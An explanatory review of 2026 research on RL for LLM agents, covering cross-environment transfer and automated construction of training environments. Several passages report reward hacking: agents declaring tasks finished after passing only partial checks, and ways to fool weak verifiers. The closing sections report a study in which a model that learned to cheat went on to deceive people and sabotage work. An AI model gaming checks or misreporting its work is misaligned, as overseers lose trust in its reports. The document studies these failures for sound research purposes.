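The studies of maths, code and chat tested models on written questions. An agent instead takes many steps, sees the result of each one, and has to work out how its environment responds. When small models learn to do this through RL, their gains carry over well to harder tasks in the same environment. The gains carry over only weakly to environments with other tools, where the training sometimes makes the models worse. They carry over much better when the tools stay the same and only the subject changes.

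### What changes when an agent moves

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways environments can differ: the background knowledge a task requires, what the agent observes, and which actions it can take. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent reads long product pages and can search or click. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, it reads short descriptions of rooms and types commands such as "open fridge". In SearchQA, it needs some knowledge of the world to answer questions with the help of a search engine.

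Environments also respond to mistakes differently. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, so the agent gets no hint about what was wrong. BabyAI, a simple grid world, lists the valid actions at every step. An agent trained there can learn to pick from the list, a habit that fails in environments without one.

### Harder tasks and new environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in these four environments and in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items in Minecraft. They classed each environment's tasks as easy or hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them before training. RL on only the easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score from 44.1 to 88.1 percent on easy tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 percent on hard ones. The gain was larger on the hard tasks, which it had not practised, partly because it had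 more room to improve there. Training on easy ALFWorld tasks raised its score on hard ones from 21.4 to 89.7 percent. "Hard" here means hard for a small model in a simple simulation, so these results don't show that practice on short tasks prepares an agent for projects lasting weeks.

The gains were much smaller when Xi and colleagues trained a model in one environment and tested it in the other four. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and by 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of 0.08. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 50.7 and 3.3 points, a ratio of 0.07. One would expect ratios this low if training mainly improves performance on tasks similar to the training tasks.

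These averages combine gains and losses. The larger model improved in 15 of the 20 pairs of training and test environments and got worse in five. Its biggest improvement was in WebShop after training in SearchQA, where its score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 percent. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. In SearchQA it learned to search for the key details and to pick out the relevant parts of long results, which is also useful for shopping. But training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3 percent. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions.

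They also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. It generally scored at least as well in the second environment as a model trained only there, and its score in the first fell little. For example, after training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 percent in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 percent for a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3 percent. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a random mixture of them.

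A developer can therefore keep training a model in new environments without it losing much of what it learned earlier, which makes it practical to fix weaknesses one at a time. Training had a less reliable effect on performance in environments it did not include. For example, TextCraft training had raised the WebShop score to 38.3 percent, but BabyAI training afterwards lowered it to 23.0 percent. The order of training also mattered, as training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

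### When training damages other skills

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that RL in one environment usually made an agent worse in others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first prepared two versions of it. One had a short course of RL in WebShop, and the other learned to imitate recorded attempts in every environment except Sokoban.

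The table shows the results for the version that learned by imitation. All 12 scores in environments outside the RL training fell.

| Environment used for RL | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other three (points) | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
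| ALFWorld | 60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why some environments did less damage. They settled on how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured by the length of the observations, and how much planning a task takes, measured by the number of steps. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both. Realism did not seem to help, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less damage than a simulated household.

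The amount of learning could also explain part of the pattern, because training in ALFWorld led to the largest gain in the training environment and the largest loss in others. To check this, Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to about 68 points. The average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, matching the loss from training in WebShop but remaining smaller than the loss from ALFWorld. Both the environment and the amount of training therefore seem to affect how much performance falls elsewhere.

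Many properties could explain a ranking of only four environments, so Liu and colleagues tested one directly. They added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as a mention in ALFWorld of a monitor showing a random shopping page. Compared with RL without the added text, scores outside the training environment rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 2.8 points. This is good evidence that learning to ignore distractions helps. But the agent still did worse than before RL in 14 of the 15 comparisons, so the added text mostly made the losses smaller.

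Written reasoning had a larger effect. A model that reasoned step by step during RL in ALFWorld scored 30.5 percent in WebShop, while one that gave its actions directly scored 1.0 percent. When trained on Sokoban, the model without reasoning improved more at Sokoban (60.7 points, compared with 35.7) but did worse in all three other environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that without reasoning a model learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. But they also tested the models trained without reasoning in the same way, so part of the difference may come from the test conditions.

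The earlier imitation reduced the drop in scores in the environments it covered. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent in the version without imitation, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent in the version with it. The imitation data left out Sokoban, and there the version with imitation lost more. After RL in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, while the score of the version without imitation stayed near 13 percent.

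Preparation may also help explain why Liu and colleagues saw losses where Xi and colleagues saw small gains. Liu and colleagues' Llama model had only recently learned some of the skills they tested, and further RL may easily erode new skills. Xi and colleagues started from Qwen models without special preparation. The two studies also used different environments and model families, so neither average should serve as a general estimate.

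### From office work to software

A larger model gave more encouraging results. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks. (They work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing such data is useful.) The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and command-line terminals, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 steps. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then trained it with RL on the same tasks.

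| Test | Before (percent) | After (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The average gain on the five outside tests was 5.4 points, or 0.31 of the gain on new tasks from the training collection. This ratio is about four times the one Xi and colleagues found, but its denominator is very uncertain because there were only 40 new tasks from the collection. The model solved 11 of them instead of four, a rise from 10.0 to 27.5 percent.

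The outside tests also differ in how new they were to the model. Mehta and colleagues modelled their training tasks on Toolathlon, reused some of its tools, and included command-line terminals in the training. The best evidence of transfer comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which covers a field that the training tasks left out. The model solved about 42 more of its 731 tasks.

Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training. On one task, the original model wrote an incomplete list of 44 library books, read its own file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two versions of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing. It was also more careful in software work. The share of SWE-Bench Pro attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent after training, and the average number of lines added fell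 from 416 to 112.

Some of the improvement may come from the agent using more tools and finishing more of its attempts, because RL rewarded both. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.4 out of 1 for using several tools and finishing normally. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of imitating Kimi K2.6, and it consists of a single training run.

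### The same tools with different subjects

Terminal agents do all their work by typing commands on a computer, whether they are repairing a server or analysing data. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) present River, a recipe for training such agents. They think a model gets its basic skills, such as writing a correct search command, from pretraining and imitation. In their view, RL then mainly teaches it how to use those skills over many steps, for example by looking around before acting or giving up an approach that keeps failing.

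To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label which of 60 skills an 8-billion-parameter agent used on each task before and after RL. Skills that were rare before RL remained rare, but the agent used quite different combinations of skills on the same tasks. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour ranked the successful one higher 74 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for a predictor based on its skills and 50 percent for guessing.

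Yao and colleagues tested directly whether changing two of an agent's habits would improve its performance. In one run they penalised the agent for steps that nearly repeated an earlier command and its result, and its test scores improved. In another they rewarded it for checking its work before finishing, and it checked more often but its scores did not improve. The second result weakens the case that more frequent testing explains the software gains that Mehta and colleagues found, since an agent may test its work more often because it is more capable.

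The other part of River is choosing better environments. Yao and colleagues started with a public collection from *Tmax* (2026), whose own agents had also improved at repairing software and at AIME, the maths exam. GPT-5.4 judged only 36 percent of the environments to be sound. The most common fault was a weak verifier. One task asks the agent to write a program that generates a report, but the verifier never runs the program. It only checks that the report contains certain lines, so an agent could pass by typing those lines itself. Yao and colleagues removed the faulty environments, then those that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, leaving about 3,500.

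RL on the filtered set, which had less than 30 percent of the original environments, improved scores more than RL on the full collection. Across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average gain was 106 percent larger on one terminal test and 30 percent larger on another. The comparison is not exact, because Yao and colleagues took the figures for the full collection from the original report and changed some technical settings. Their filter also removed very difficult tasks, which may have helped small models by giving them more successes to learn from. The filter still let many faults through. When Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked a sample without access to the first verdicts, its verdicts matched for 94 of the 105 environments first labelled faulty but only 6 of the 15 first labelled sound.

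Yao and colleagues then divided the filtered tasks into eight subjects and varied how many they used for RL. On about 300 new tasks covering all eight, the agent scored 32.3 percent before RL, 53.9 after RL on all eight subjects, 53.6 after RL on four and 49.2 after RL on two. Those two were debugging and managing computer systems, with about 800 environments in total. Even so, the agent's score rose by an average of 17 points across the other six subjects, compared with 14 in those two.

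That is a transfer ratio above 1, while Xi and colleagues found one below 0.1. The main reason for the difference is probably that only the subject changed in the terminal experiment. The agent typed the same kinds of command and read the same kinds of output, and all the tasks came from one collection. This suggests that much of what a small agent learns through RL is how to work with a particular set of tools. A company that gave its agent a terminal for every job might therefore get good transfer between subjects without the agent becoming better at learning unfamiliar tools.

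### Does variety matter more than choice?

Adding environments can also add training, so it is not a fair test of variety. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of environments from zero to 1,978, and an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments. But half of the gain came from one test of web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 percent, so the model may have mostly learned one important skill rather than a general ability. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports steady gains from 50 to 75 to 85 environments. The first step produced the larger gain, but it added 25 environments and the second added only 10, so the difference is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

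*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. The Apple researchers generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps, such as shops and music players, and trained 849 models on different selections. They could spread the same number of tasks over a few apps or many, such as 4,096 tasks over 8 apps with 512 each or 64 apps with 64 each. As the number of tasks grew, adding apps became more useful than adding tasks to the existing apps. Changing the data inside an app, such as its products and customers, also became more useful than writing new tasks.

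Szot and colleagues also fitted a formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones. When the formula included the mix of apps, tasks and data, its average error was about 0.03 on a standardised score, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Each task supplied one recorded attempt to learn from, so the number of tasks roughly fixed the amount of training. The difference in error is strong evidence that the mix matters for agents of this kind. However, the models learned by imitating these attempts, because running RL for every selection would have taken too many resources, and the results might differ under RL.

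In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using 373 tools for general work, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. After imitation on 48,000 examples and RL on 3,200 tasks, it gained 22 points on average across nine outside tests. A model given the same amount of data and training, all of it on web-search tasks, did well at search but improved little or got worse at other work. Widening the range of tools and tasks also raised outside scores more than adding data did, even with a quarter as many examples. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) gives some further support. In that study, RL on 20,000 artificial coding problems from four environments improved maths performance more than RL on 25,000 real contest problems did, although the two sets differed in other ways besides variety.

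These results fit with River if the kind of variety matters. Adding new tools and apps helped in the experiments by Szot, Chen and their colleagues, while going from four subjects to eight with the same tools made no difference in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Variety before RL can also matter. Yao and colleagues prepared two models with 13,600 recorded attempts each, covering few basic skills for one model and many for the other. The models scored about the same before RL, but the one prepared on more skills did much better afterwards.

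The choice of environments matters because a faulty one can train the wrong behaviour even when the agent also trains on many others, as BabyAI's effect on WebShop and the weak verifiers in Tmax suggest. The best-supported approach is therefore to add environments with new tools and remove those that reward shortcuts. These experiments don't test whether transfer from RL keeps improving on a fixed training budget as the number of environments rises into the thousands, which is the main prediction of those who compare RL with GPT-3.

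### What the strongest models show

Leading models have meanwhile become useful for a much wider range of work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

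This is good evidence against the idea that models improve only at maths, code and other tasks a program can easily check. It is much weaker evidence of transfer, because the developers keep their training tasks secret and may have bought some that resemble freelance projects. Fable 5.2 could have a large lead over the two other models because it is better at unfamiliar work, or because it has had more practice at this type of work.

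Protein design raises the same question in a field further from office work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*. The tests are good evidence that those designs worked, and misleading answer formats cannot explain the result. But specialised models helped to supply the protein sequences and choose candidates, and GPT-6's training may have included biology tasks. Much of the result may also come from GPT-6's coding skill, which let it use existing biology software. That would be valuable transfer, even if RL on code taught the model no biology.

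Only a developer could settle this question, by leaving all protein tasks or all design projects out of one model's later training and comparing that model with an otherwise identical one that was trained on them.

### Bad habits transfer too

If RL changes how an agent goes about its work, it can spread bad habits as well as good ones. One bad habit is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Yao and colleagues saw a mild form of it when they gave agents partial credit in another set of environments with many weak verifiers. The agents learned to satisfy some of the checks and then declare the task finished. Their scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside tests. Agents that had first imitated a broader range of skills avoided this, perhaps because they could more often solve the tasks properly.

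Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also began to misbehave in other situations, including by deceiving people and sabotaging work, without being trained to. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. When they told the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This suggests that the model had generalised a readiness to break rules more than any particular trick for passing tests. A low transfer ratio for useful skills therefore doesn't guarantee that the side effects of training will transfer as little.

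## How training environments can be built automatically

Lambert's estimate of about a million environments per RL run would be hard to reach if people built each one by hand. For some kinds of task, software can now do most of the building. A typical pipeline starts from source material, sets up a workspace for the agent, produces a task and a verifier, and confirms that a solution exists. It then matches the difficulty to the current model and removes duplicates and leaked answers. After a round of training, the developers study which kinds of task the model still fails and use the pipeline to make more of them.

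In the simplest example, the pipeline adds a bug to a working program. Suppose an online shop's code gives a discount on orders of at least ten items, using the condition "quantity >= 10". The pipeline changes this to "quantity > 10", so an order of exactly ten items loses its discount. The shop's programmers had already written a test that orders ten items and checks the price. That test passed before the change and fails after it, so it can be used to score an agent's attempt to repair the bug.

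### From a working program to a repair task

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 tasks this way from 128 Python projects. They started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also left out the 12 projects used in SWE-bench, the test they planned to run afterwards.

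An AI agent then had up to 100 steps to install each project and run its tests. A person checked the agent's instructions and confirmed that more than 80 percent of the tests passed. The researchers saved each working installation once and shared it among all the tasks from that project. This took 295 gigabytes of storage, and they estimate that a separate copy for each task would have taken 50 to 150 terabytes.

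The pipeline creates bugs in several ways. The cheapest method makes random edits without a language model, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator, as in the shop example. In other methods, a language model adds a bug to a function, rewrites a function from its description alone (which often introduces bugs by accident), or undoes an improvement that a programmer once made. The pipeline can also combine several bugs into a harder task. After each edit, it runs the project's tests and keeps the edit only if at least one test that passed before now fails. It kept about half of the candidates.

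A language model then reads the edit, a failing test and the test output, and writes a bug report like the ones users post. For the shop, it might write that orders of exactly ten items cost too much, without saying which line is wrong. The agent's repair has to make the failing test pass without breaking the tests that still passed after the edit. Without the second condition, an agent could succeed by giving every customer the discount. The original code passes all these tests, so a solution exists.

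Some of these bugs are better training material than others. Yang and colleagues trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 507 successful repairs of one kind of bug, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. The copies trained on undone improvements, accidental errors and random edits solved between 8.6 and 9.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The copy trained on bugs that a language model had added on purpose solved only 5.7 percent, although such bugs passed the filter more often than the others. Random edits, which cost almost nothing to make, were therefore about as useful for training as undoing real programmers' improvements.

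The tasks are small, and a typical bug changes about five lines. *SWE-Hub* (2026) criticises most pipelines of this type for producing tasks in a single format, often short repairs. Fifty thousand such tasks give a model a lot of practice, but only at a narrow part of a programmer's job.

### What a faulty verifier costs

On a hard task, even a verifier with a small error rate can give much of its reward to wrong answers. Suppose that 5 percent of attempts are right and all of these pass, but 2 percent of the wrong attempts also pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 right ones and 19 wrong ones earn a reward, so about 28 percent of the rewards go to wrong answers. That share would rise to about two thirds if only 1 percent of attempts were right, and fall to about 2 percent if half were right.

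RL can make this worse because it makes rewarded behaviour more common. In the shop example, an agent might write code that recognises the order used in the test and returns the expected price. If this works, the model will do it more often, and the 2 percent will grow.

A verifier can also reject right answers, for example by requiring an exact error message that the bug report never mentions. The model then gets fewer successes to learn from and may learn to avoid a good approach. Yao and colleagues found that faults like these were common in a public collection of terminal environments. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked soundness first, explaining that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

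### Matching the difficulty to the model

A model learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and some fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^8 and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^8. The chance that the group is informative is therefore

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate p | Chance that a group of eight is informative |
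|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

At a success rate of 70 percent, the chance is still 0.94. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping tasks at that point. A developer who does so must have another reason, probably that the model has little left to learn from them.

The developer has to estimate p from the model's attempts. Eight attempts are too few for hard tasks, since a model with a 10 percent success rate has a 43 percent chance of failing all eight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a looser filter for its general tool-use tasks, which keeps a task if the model solves it at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a 1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of passing this filter, and one with a 3 percent success rate has a 95 percent chance.

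However, such a filter offers little protection against bad verifiers. If a task is impossible but its verifier wrongly accepts 2 percent of attempts, the task will pass the filter 87 percent of the time, and every reward it gives will be for a wrong answer. Separate checks matter most for tasks that a model rarely solves.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much practice is wasted when nobody adjusts the difficulty. A Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters made four attempts to fix each planted bug. In 47 of the 63 groups of attempts all four failed, and in three all four succeeded, so the model could learn from only 21 percent of the groups.

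Their remedy uses a stronger model as a teacher. The student had failed every attempt at 47 tasks, and the teacher solved 17 of them at least once. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's repairs on tasks that the teacher solves at least half the time. It then tries the tasks again, and RL uses those that it now solves sometimes, but less often than the teacher. In a small trial, 12 steps of imitation moved three of five tasks from never solved to sometimes solved. The model that plants the bugs also gets a reward when a bug is useful for imitation or RL, so it learns to plant bugs of the right difficulty.

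Starting from 101 real issues, the full method raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7 to 31.7 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks were not part of the training, the score rose from 11.0 to 17.2 percent. Training the student only to imitate the teacher on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks gave 30.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro but 9.8 percent on Terminal-Bench. This resembles the contrast Huan and colleagues found between RL and imitation in maths. But the teacher clearly mattered too, because the student reached only 13.1 percent on Terminal-Bench when it learned from its own attempts alone. Planted bugs alone therefore produced about two percentage points of transfer.

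### Leaks, duplicates and the next round

An agent may be able to look up the answer instead of working it out. A software project usually contains a record of every past change, so the correct condition for the shop's discount would still be in it. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that feeds a million proposed code changes to agents that write tasks. Each environment starts by running commands that remove information about later changes. A different kind of leak occurs when training tasks overlap with the final test, which is why Yang and colleagues excluded the SWE-bench projects.

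Duplicate tasks are less harmful but waste training. The data-analysis library pandas supplied 2,277 of the SWE-smith tasks, and a model would learn little more from a hundred altered operators in similar functions than from ten. Yang and colleagues also found that training on repeated solutions to easy tasks made the model worse, so they used at most three solutions per task.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how one company runs the whole cycle. For coding tasks, the work passes through a series of agents:

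1. One agent decides whether a project can run in isolation and whether a program can check the results. It then picks a starting point in the project's history and specifies what the tests should cover.
2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that gives away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, for tests that don't match the description and for ways to cheat.
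5. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts any parts that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for checking.

The company checks a task again whenever a new RL run uses it, because each run's attempts may expose a fault that earlier attempts did not. It also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding it for how difficult and correct they are.

For other work, employees and partner firms use the latest model in their jobs and send back records of its use. The pipeline builds imitations of the business software they used and recreates the situations in which the model failed, so the patching Reed describes is partly automatic at DeepSeek. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributes essentially all the gains in this stage of training to better tasks and environments. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the finding by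 Yao and colleagues that training on a smaller set of sound environments can work better than training on a larger set full of faults.

### Generating a whole world of tools

Many tasks don't involve a program that a pipeline can break, but a language model can write the entire environment for them. The procedure in *DeepSeek-V3.2* starts with a category of task, such as planning a trip. An agent searches the web for information about hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores it in a database. It then writes a set of tools, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.

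Next, the agent proposes an easy task along with two programs, one that solves it and one that checks the solution. The solving program may use the tools but may not read the database directly, which ensures that the task is possible for another agent with the same tools. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the programs until the solution passes. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

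One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost no more than 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. If there were ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible plans. A sensible agent can rule out most of them quickly, but it still has to search, whereas checking a finished plan takes only a few dozen lookups.

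After filtering, DeepSeek had 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of its own model succeeded on 12 percent of first attempts, and GPT-5 on 62 percent.

The company then tested transfer by training a model with RL on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, and on two tests of operating other software through a standard interface. A version trained with RL only in search and coding environments did not improve on any of the three. This agrees with the evidence from Szot, Chen and their colleagues that new tools matter. But all three tests, like the training tasks, involve calling functions over many steps, so the model was applying a familiar procedure to new tools.

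### Letting a model set its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without outside training data altogether. In their system, one model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of these three things from the others:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce that output.
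- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes a program that also works on further examples it has not seen.

The pipeline accepts a program if it runs without errors, avoids functions that could damage the computer and gives the same output when run twice. The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 minus its success rate on that task, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A task that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. The pipeline started with only one program, which returns whatever input it receives.

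This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on maths tests. Zhao and colleagues compare the 15.2-point gain in maths with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained with RL on coding problems that people had selected. But four of those six had less room to improve, because they started from a version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions and scored 37.0 percent in maths. The other two started from the same coding model and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

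That is still far less than 15.2. But the self-taught model scored only about two points higher than the ordinary instruction-following version, so much of its gain may be ability that other training would also have brought out. A model from the same project also did worse on tasks outside code in Hu and colleagues' tests, probably partly because of its answer format.

Later work applied the same idea to software repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both plants bugs and repairs them. It outperformed a baseline trained on human data throughout training. It also outperformed a model that only repaired bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that fresh tasks help as the model improves.

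*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) moved from single questions to environments with many steps. A model writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a program, together with a hint, and then plays with and without the hint. If the hint helps a lot, the environment is solvable but the model has not yet mastered it. The reward for designing an environment combines the difference the hint makes with a bonus if the model wins between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

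Training on the games raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3 percent, compared with 53.0 percent after training on an existing collection of environments that people had engineered. The training transferred to tests less like the games, but the gains there were smaller. They averaged 13.2 points on four sets of logic and calculation puzzles, which resemble the generated games, and 2.9 points on the maths, science and coding tests. When the model designed tool-use environments instead, it again gained most on the test most like them, improving by 13.9 points there and by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others.

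The experiment also gives some direct evidence that variety helps. Generating games for two kinds of reasoning skill instead of six, with everything else the same, lowered the result from 58.3 percent to 53.7 percent. Unlike most of the agent studies, this is a controlled comparison under RL, though it covers only a few kinds of skill.

### How the three methods compare

| | Altering real code | Generating a tool world | A model setting its own problems |
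|---|---|---|---|
| Published system | Yang and colleagues | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Zhao and colleagues |
| Starting material | 128 Python projects with tests | Task categories and data from the web | One trivial program |
| Tasks | 50,137 | 4,417, in 1,827 environments | New ones at each training step |
| Main cost | $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time | Up to 100 attempts at each candidate task | Repeated attempts at each proposed task |
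| Outside tests | From 6.8 to 40.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified | Gains on three tool-use tests | Gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths for two models |

These results don't show which method is best, because the starting models and tests differ. The large gain from SWE-smith came from imitation learning rather than RL. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 of its successful repairs. The gain shows that the tasks are useful for training, but not how well RL on them would generalise to other tasks.

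The $1,360 covers bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. At the same rate, reports for all of them would have brought the total to about $2,400, or five cents a task. Writing a task is also cheap with the two other methods, where most of the effort goes into checking whether the task is sound and suitably difficult.

### Reshaping environments around a weakness

A developer can also keep an existing environment and change how the agent interacts with it. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps a layer of software around an environment without changing its tasks or verifier. The layer can change the starting state, for example by hiding a mug in a drawer when the task is to put it on a desk. It can also change what the agent sees or is allowed to do, or join two tasks into a longer one.

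A language model chooses the changes by reviewing the agent's attempts and identifying a weakness. It then writes a change that targets the weakness and tests the agent on the new version. If that version is impossible or too easy, the model revises or discards it. In the shop example, if an agent submits its repair without running the failing test, the model could change the layer to refuse any submission until the agent has run the tests. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) likewise reuses environments that have already passed checks, adding faults to them or making them harder.

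Most experiments in *EnvHarness* leave the model's parameters unchanged. The researchers turn the model's attempts into written advice, which it can read when it faces new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.7 percent of tasks without advice, 50.1 percent with advice drawn from SWE-smith tasks and 52.6 percent with advice from reshaped environments. These scores vary by one to three points between runs, so the lead over SWE-smith could be partly luck. The lead was wider when each method had 300 environments, with scores of 54.8 percent for reshaped environments and 50.4 percent for SWE-smith.

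Huang and colleagues also tried RL, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated household ALFWorld. On the types of task it had trained on, the model scored 87.9 percent after training in environments reshaped to target its weaknesses and 81.4 percent after training in the original ones. On new types of task, it scored 88.8 and 89.6 percent respectively. Reshaping the environments therefore improved performance on the trained types of task but made no real difference to transfer.

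### Why a model can set tasks it cannot solve

A model can learn something new from tasks it wrote itself, because writing a task is often easier than solving it. The model that breaks the shop's discount only has to change one character, and the pipeline keeps the original code as the answer. The agent that repairs the code has to find that character among thousands of lines.

A model can also build a task around a hidden answer. For example, it can choose two large prime numbers, write a program that multiplies them, and show a solver only the product. Running the program is easy, but the solver has to find the factors. For the trip to Hangzhou, the model doesn't need to know the best plan, as long as it can state the conditions and check them. In both cases the reward comes from running a program, so the model can learn from solutions it could not reliably produce when it wrote the task.

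A useful task must be hard but still within the solver's reach. If the prime numbers have 300 digits each, the solver will never succeed and will learn nothing. The task designer therefore needs some sense of what the solver can almost do, which must come from training or from records of earlier attempts. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed both the environment designer's training and its memory of past environments, the model's average score fell to 40.5 percent, almost ten points below its starting score.

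Models that write their own tasks also tend to repeat themselves. In *SPADE*, the designer normally reads documents from a large collection of web pages, textbooks and similar material before writing each environment. Without these documents, it once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even with the documents, a designer cannot produce environments more complex than its underlying model can write.

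Errors are harder to detect when the same model writes both the solution and the verifier. If the model misinterprets the task, both programs may contain the same mistake, and the verifier will then accept a wrong solution. DeepSeek reduces this risk by using separate agents for building, solving and inspecting, but agents based on the same model may still miss the same mistakes.

Some tasks have no established correct answer to hide from the solver. For example, a model could write a task in which the solver must choose which of five research projects to work on for the next month, and record its own choice as correct. RL would then teach the solver to agree with that model, whether or not its judgement was good. This limits the method's usefulness for training AI researchers, whose most important decisions are often of this type.

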